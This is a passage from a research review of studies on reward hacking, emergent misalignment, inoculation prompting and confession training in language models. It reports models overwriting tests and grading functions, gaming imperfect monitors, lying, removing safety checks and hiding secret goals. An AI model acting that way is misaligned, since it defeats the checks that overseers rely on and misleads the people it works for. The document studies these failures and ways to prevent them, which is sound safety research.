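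Later training removed most of the severe effects, such as attempts to overwrite tests. The milder effects that remained tended to be larger after RL than after SFT. Hu and colleagues think this is because RL trains on the model's own samples, while SFT trains on text from outside the model. If so, on-policy sampling can preserve an unwanted tendency for the same reason that it preserves old skills. But RL and SFT also used different training signals, so this preliminary study cannot confirm the explanation.

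Some models hack rewards without special training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models scored well on the stated reward but poorly on hidden safety goals, and that RL did not correct this.

### Over-optimization in offline preference training

When the reward is a learned model of human preferences, hacking often takes the form of over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its labels. Optimizing against the second model, by RL or by choosing the best of several samples, eventually lowered the first model's scores. With both methods, the policy's samples exposed errors in the learned reward.

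Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is susceptible to reward hacking, even though it has no separate reward model and draws no samples during training. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts, using DPO and two related losses, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its win rate rose and then fell. With a weak penalty on this drift, most runs performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

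A formula that Gao and colleagues had proposed for RL also fitted these offline runs. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The largest model over-optimized less than the smallest, and IPO less than DPO.

The similar curves can have different causes. In RL, the policy samples a response that the reward model overrates. In DPO, the loss doesn't determine the probability of unseen responses. Suppose the data contain two conflicting judgments, one for response A over B and the other for B over A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss. So does one that gives A and B the same tiny probability and puts nearly all the rest on response C, which no one has judged. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a single preference and saw probability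 move to unseen responses in this way.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, traced part of the problem to the source of the samples. For small $\beta\Delta$, the DPO loss is approximately

$$\log 2-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]+\tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

The middle term favors the winning responses. The last term penalizes drift, and its gradient matches that of the KL penalty when responses are sampled from the current policy. With stored responses, the two gradients diverge as the policy changes, so the penalty weakens as drift grows.

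One remedy for over-optimization multiplies each preference pair's loss by how much more likely the model has become to produce both responses since training began, up to a cap. This imitates on-policy sampling without new text or labels. It reduced over-optimization, especially when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, but it cannot provide preference judgments for responses outside the dataset.

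*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) adds a term to its online method that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses, since new labels can correct mistaken guesses about them. Its offline method reverses the term's sign and discourages such responses, because no new labels arrive to correct the mistakes. Fresh samples help much less when the labels are unreliable, as the earlier comparison of true and learned judges showed.

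### Interventions that change the reward

The researchers who built the LeetCode environment used it to compare ways of preventing hacking. Without any intervention, Qwen3-4B hacked in about 79% of test responses. In another 14% it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the grading function.

Two of the interventions, a penalty and screening, rely on a monitor that flags hacks. The penalty subtracts the value of a correct answer from a flagged response's reward, and screening drops flagged responses from the update. Both change how much each response counts in the update without changing the sampling rule. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking near zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9%.

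That small rise resembles the perfect-labels result, but with on-policy samples. Screening gives hacks no weight, so there is no training signal against the code they share with some correct answers. Correct programs that also replaced the grading function still earned full reward and became more common. A penalty, by contrast, makes that shared code less likely whenever it appears in a hack.

A penalty for hacking can fail when the monitor is imperfect. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, and a successful hack earned 3.5. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks and cut their reward to 0.5, the average hack earned $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$. This was still more than an honest wrong answer earned, and the model learned to hack in one of the three runs with such a monitor. A larger penalty could have made hacking earn less than an honest wrong answer.

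Penalizing responses flagged by a monitor of the model's internal activations kept hacking at zero, even though the monitor was only 80% accurate during training. A judge model with about 50% accuracy also worked as a penalty because it caught most hacks, but its many false alarms slowed the trained model's progress in learning to code honestly. When the judge was used to screen responses instead, the trained model learned to hack in two of three runs. Results varied greatly between runs, and three runs per condition are too few to rank the methods precisely.

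*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also changes the training signal. In its coding environment, models first tried hacks that failed, returned to honest solutions, and later found hacks that worked. Adding a constraint on the model's internal representations to the training signal suppressed hacking more robustly than steering those representations only during generation.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restricted each update to directions typical of training without hacks, while leaving the samples and the reward unchanged. The restriction delayed hacking on mathematics problems and better preserved performance.

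### Interventions that change the samples

Recontextualization reverses the perfect-labels procedure. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025), the model generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and is then trained on those responses under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. For example, it might generate a response after being told to be honest, then be trained as though it had been told to lie. The flawed reward function stays the same. Inoculation prompting instead asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request afterwards. This method gave modest and very uneven protection in the LeetCode runs.

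Azarbal and colleagues tested four flawed training signals:

- a judge that applied an easily gamed standard, such as counting keywords;
- coding tests that included a wrong answer;
- a reward that favored lies which a weak detector missed;
- a reward for sycophancy as well as quality.

Recontextualization reduced the targeted misbehaviour in all four settings. In the setting with gameable standards, GPT-4.1-mini gamed them less after training than before. Using the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them increased gaming in that setting, whether the prompt encouraged exploits, discouraged them or did neither. The benefit therefore came from using different prompts for generation and training, which makes the data off-policy.

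Only the lie-detector experiment used GRPO. The others selected good samples and applied SFT, in one or more rounds. Azarbal and colleagues later found that part of the benefit in the GRPO runs came from an interaction with clipping. This is probably because changing the prompt changes each token's probability before any learning takes place, so the ratios that GRPO clips no longer start at 1. Better samples therefore do not fully explain the lower rate of lying in that experiment.

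Recontextualization also has drawbacks. In the sycophancy experiment, the model scored about 55.5% on IFEval with recontextualization and 57.6% with ordinary training. One possible cause is that the model learns to ignore its instructions, since many of its honest answers now follow a request to lie. When the lie detector caught 95% of lies instead of 70%, ordinary training left 4.4% of responses deceptive, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization.

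## How narrow training on misbehaviour or honesty spreads

A model that learns to hack on one set of tasks often hacks on similar ones, but the effects of some narrow training spread much further. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained insecure code, with no warning to the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

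*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that work. SFT on secure answers to the same requests did not cause broad misalignment. Neither did SFT on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. SFT gave the same responses the same weight in both insecure datasets, so the code alone cannot have caused the spread. Betley and colleagues' explanation is that only the unrequested insecure code implies a malicious author.

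Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it far from universal across 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Where it does occur, it may be because general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, shows that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training topic if a KL term is added to the loss, but that general misalignment reaches a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations.

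### Bad answers from another model and from the model itself

The first demonstration used no reward, and its insecure code was written by Claude, so the training text was off-policy. Dubiński and colleagues later compared training on off-policy text with training on the model's own answers. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, averaged over three runs.

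| Model and training data | Another model's answers (%) | Own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, about 4,500 prompts | 57.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, about 5,900 prompts | 35.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | 56.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | 51.4 | 46.4 |

Emergent misalignment clearly does not require text from another model, but it is less certain whether such text makes the problem worse. The two code experiments took their off-policy answers from the same source, yet their misalignment rates differ by 22 points, a larger gap than three of the four differences between authors in the table. For security advice, training on GPT-4.1's own answers caused more misalignment than training on Qwen's.

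The code that GPT-4.1 wrote was also not strictly on-policy. The researchers asked for vulnerable code for teaching, then trained the model on that code with a plain request as the prompt. As in the earlier pirate test, the model wrote the text but would rarely have written it in response to the training prompt.

Off-policy text can also produce misaligned answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, some faulty and some good. Within 5 to 10 steps, some models became both incoherent and mildly misaligned, and faulty data had only slightly worse effects than good data. Both problems shrank when GPT-4o made minimal edits to the human text before training. Wang and colleagues think this effect is separate from emergent misalignment, because the checkpoints that remained coherent showed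 negligible misalignment.

### RL with a reward for wrong answers

The experiments so far used SFT, in which every training answer shows the model what misbehaviour looks like. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a reward alone could have the same effect. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with RL on requests for code and for health, legal and car-repair advice. One grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and the other rewarded secure code or accurate advice. They repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without safety data.

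Before this training, both versions scored 0% for misalignment on 44 questions designed to elicit malicious or illegal suggestions. Models rewarded for good answers stayed aligned, while those rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned as training went on, reaching significant rates in many of the subjects. The exception was o3-mini on health advice, where the run collapsed and never achieved a high reward. Later checkpoints were also less coherent, so the researchers evaluated the last one that stayed below a limit on incoherent answers.

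The two graders scored samples from the same starting model on the same kinds of request, so the difference in outcome comes from the reward. Wang and colleagues had considered that SFT might produce broad misalignment by distilling a malicious prompt into the student through detailed text. A single score per response carries far less information than that text, so they conclude that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

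Their study of GPT-4o's internal activations supports this. They found a direction, which they call the toxic persona, that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing misaligned versions the other way suppressed the misalignment. Pushing GPT-4o along it also lowered the model's loss on every dataset of incorrect advice, with no other change to the model, so adopting such a character is one quick way to fit the data. After RL that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini's written reasoning also mentioned alternative personas more often, including a "bad boy persona".

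The starting model mattered more under RL than under SFT. Under RL, helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version, whereas helpful-only and ordinary GPT-4o reacted about equally to SFT on incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the initial model's behaviour influences the outcome more when the training method is on-policy.

The earlier formulas show how this could happen. Suppose two models each give wrong health advice in 10% of samples. In the safety-trained model, 9.9% of samples are careless mistakes and 0.1% are deliberately malicious. In the helpful-only model, 8% are careless and 2% are malicious. If RL keeps only wrong answers, in their original proportions, malicious answers become 1% of the first model's output and 20% of the second's. SFT on a fixed dataset would instead move both models toward the dataset's proportion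 of malicious answers.

The hypothesis still needs a direct test, because the SFT runs used GPT-4o while the RL runs used o3-mini, and the two methods differ in their training signal as well as their samples. The equal scores of 0% also don't show whether the two versions of o3-mini differed in how they gave bad advice before training. A better experiment would run SFT and RL on the same pair of starting models.

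### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

Many developers accidentally reward hacks, whereas none would deliberately reward bad medical advice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the company's own coding environments. As Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the model first learns about possible hacks from synthetic documents or its prompt, then trains with RL on coding tasks where the hacks work. Models that learned to hack later showed misaligned behaviour on unrelated tests.

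Dubiński and colleagues report that subsequent safety training with RLHF removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with two OLMo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models, and ran the same RL with the hacks disabled as a control. Hacking was easy to produce, but its effect on wider misalignment was inconsistent. When the prompt described the hacks, the most misaligned runs averaged 4% to 6% misaligned behaviour across the tests. When the models learned about the hacks from documents instead, the four OLMo runs averaged 6% to 13%. Most of the increase came from one scenario about framing a colleague, where the rate reached 65% in one run.

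RL was not the only source of misalignment in those models. The documents alone significantly raised the misalignment scores of the larger OLMo and GPT-OSS models before any RL, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own models. The smaller OLMo also became slightly more misaligned in its control run. The high average scores after RL therefore overstate how much the reward for hacking contributed.

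Other experiments found even less spread. In one, researchers used RL without any such documents to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of coding environments with exploitable flaws. The models learned to hack and tried hacks in new environments, but still scored near zero on tests of broad misalignment. The same two models became broadly misaligned after SFT on narrow misbehaviour. The misbehaviour differed as well as the training method, so these results are not a clean comparison of RL with SFT.

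Wang and colleagues compared SFT and RL on roughly the same misbehaviour, reward hacking. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic hacks and used RL with a weak grader to train a model from the o3-mini family, which learned to hack about 80% of its programming tasks. Both models scored 0% for broad misalignment but were more deceptive than their controls. They more often gave confident answers that required tools they lacked and removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. Since SFT and RL gave similar results here, the kind of misbehaviour may matter more than the training method. A model may be less likely to associate reward hacking with malice if its training data mostly describes it as a programming trick.

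### Inoculation prompting

If misalignment spreads because of what the bad behaviour implies about the model, a developer can try to change that implication. Inoculation prompting does this by making the behaviour expected during training, for example by stating in the prompt that hacking is acceptable on this task. Unlike recontextualization, it can use the same prompt to generate the data and to train on it, so the data can remain on-policy.

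The inoculation prompt also reduces how much training has to change the model. A policy that always hacks is $\log(1/0.02)$, or 3.9 nats, from a model that hacks in 2% of responses. If the prompt already raises hacking to 90%, the distance under that prompt is only 0.1 nats.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their RL runs, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. When Khalifa and colleagues tried it on two Qwen models in their number puzzles, the models hacked in nearly every training response but almost never once the prompt was removed. Golechha and colleagues had less success. In their runs with the smaller OLMo model, misalignment on two of the tests was highest with inoculation prompts.

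A model that behaves well without the training prompt may still misbehave when the context resembles that prompt, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt in which it was described as a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model then gave misaligned answers even under a harmless prompt in which it was described as direct and honest. The harmless prompt had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained with secure code. Similar triggers also appear in models trained without inoculation. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when told to answer as a Python string.

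### Inoculation with the model's own answers

Anthropic's RL runs presumably trained on the model's own samples, while most of the SFT experiments did not. Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested whether on-policy data prevent conditional misalignment. They told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and to be truthful otherwise. For example, GPT-4.1 called Mars the eleventh planet from the Sun, and Qwen called it the 47th. They then fine-tuned each model, under the same instruction, on either its own false answers or the other model's.

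These data are only loosely on-policy, because the model wrote them before training began, which makes this a form of Self-SFT. The researchers also had to filter them, because training on a model's unfiltered samples produces almost no update on average. Their main filter, deliberately arbitrary, rejected any response containing a word that begins with "a". A judge model then removed refusals, correct answers and answers that hinted at the lie. This left 6,000 questions that both models had answered falsely.

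The table shows misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the test prompt included the training instruction. In the rows on teaching, the user requests insecure code or bad security advice for a class, and the test prompt resembles that request.

| Model and training data | Another model's answers (%) | Own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, false trivia | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia | 12.1 | 12.0 |
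| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, different filter | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, false trivia, longer instruction | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, false trivia, longer instruction | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, security advice for teaching | 3.3 | 1.3 |

Using the model's own answers roughly halved the rate of misbehaviour for GPT-4.1 on trivia and nearly eliminated it for DeepSeek, but made no difference for Qwen in two of its three trivia experiments. GPT-4.1 also stopped misbehaving under prompts that merely resembled the instruction or reversed its meaning. The exact size of the trivia effect for GPT-4.1 is uncertain because it rests on a single training run per dataset.

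Qwen's results may depend on the filter. Only 22% of its responses passed the rule about the letter "a", while 45% passed the other filter, which required at least 12 words and banned the word "was". By the earlier formula for filtered samples, these data lie about 1.5 and 0.8 nats from what Qwen would normally write under the instruction. Under the second filter, the rate of misaligned answers after training on Qwen's own text fell from 12.0% to 2.3%, while the rate after training on GPT-4.1's text hardly changed. This suggests that the first filter had made Qwen's text too unlike its usual answers to help. Dubiński and colleagues instead attribute the gap under the second filter to GPT-4.1's text becoming more foreign to Qwen. The first filter's effect on Qwen's text cannot explain the differences between models, since GPT-4.1 passed the letter rule 43% of the time and still gave misaligned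 answers in 11.6% of cases.

A further experiment varied how probable the training answers were under the student. Five models wrote false answers to the same 5,062 questions, and the researchers ranked the answers to each question by that probability. They then trained separate copies of the student on each rank. With inoculation, DeepSeek's misalignment rose from 0.2% on the most probable answers to 8.7% on the fourth rank, then fell to 7.4% on the fifth. Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8% by the fourth rank. Without inoculation, DeepSeek's rate stayed between 17.9% and 24.9% at every rank. Matching the data to the student therefore seems to help only when the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour.

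Probable answers also require smaller updates, so these models may have misbehaved less because they had changed less. None of the experiments compared models at equal distances from their starting points. The content of the lies could also matter, because the models that wrote most of the answers differed from rank to rank.

Dubiński and colleagues think inoculation worked well at Anthropic partly because the data was on-policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried an offline version, adding permission to hack to finished episodes and running SFT on them, but this did not prevent misalignment. However, this version changed both the training signal and the samples. The Anthropic tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so the large reduction is little evidence of what happens when a similar prompt returns. Another difference that may contribute is that Anthropic's models reasoned before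 answering. Including reasoning in the off-policy trivia data lowered DeepSeek's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%, though similar training did not help Qwen.

### Whose mistakes a model should confess

Desirable behaviour can also spread from narrow training, and in that case training on the model's own text can be a disadvantage. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al.) introduced self-report fine-tuning, which is SFT on short dialogues about factual questions. The assistant answers falsely in half of the dialogues. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant confirms a true answer or admits a false one. Models trained this way also become more willing to admit hidden goals in very different situations.

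In August 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared two versions of a dataset that had the same questions, format and confession wording, and differed only in the source of the false answers. They asked GPT-4.1 each multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions it got right 40% to 80% of the time. The assistant confesses to a mistake that GPT-4.1 had made in one version, and to a wrong option that GPT-4.1 never chose in the other.

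This comparison changes less than the other comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data. Only the confessed error varies, and both versions use the same scripted confession. The foreign errors come from the wrong options in the test rather than from another model's responses.

Training on foreign errors taught honesty that transferred much further than training on the model's own errors did. In one test, each model played a tutor with a secret goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. When asked directly, the model trained on foreign errors almost always admitted the goal, while the model trained on its own errors did so much less often. The gap was larger when the questions were open-ended.

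In another test, researchers presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own and told the model to defend it and conceal any mistake. After training on errors it had not made, the model confessed to wrong answers more often than to right ones by 48 percentage points. After training on its own errors, the difference was 5 points, no better than for the untrained model. Without pressure to conceal mistakes, both trained models and the untrained model confessed reliably.

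The transfer came with a large loss of factual accuracy. On new factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the model trained on foreign errors was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on GPT-4.1's own errors and 43% for the original recipe. Training on false answers teaches the model to give them, and this reduces accuracy more when the model would not have made those mistakes anyway. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

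One of two explanations tested for the weaker transfer was that a model might believe its own mistakes, so confessing them teaches it nothing about admitting a known falsehood. The experiment compared mistakes that GPT-4.1 made in an average of 13% of tries with mistakes it made in 65%. If belief were the problem, the rarer mistakes should have worked better, but the two sets gave nearly the same result on the hidden-goal test.

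Both trained models rejected wrong answers they had not written 89% of the time, which suggests they learned more than a reflex to disown their own answers. The model trained on its own errors disowned them more often than the other model did (47% against 27%), but its honesty transferred less.

Neither result settles the question. The model still sometimes believes a mistake that it makes 13% of the time, and it never makes the foreign errors, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of completely disbelieving an error from the effect of the error coming from elsewhere. An answer that the model never gives also takes more training to learn, so a larger change to the model could explain both the extra honesty and the extra errors. Chaurasia and colleagues did not compare the versions after equal amounts of change. All their results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from one random seed, and the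 concealment test used only 100 questions.
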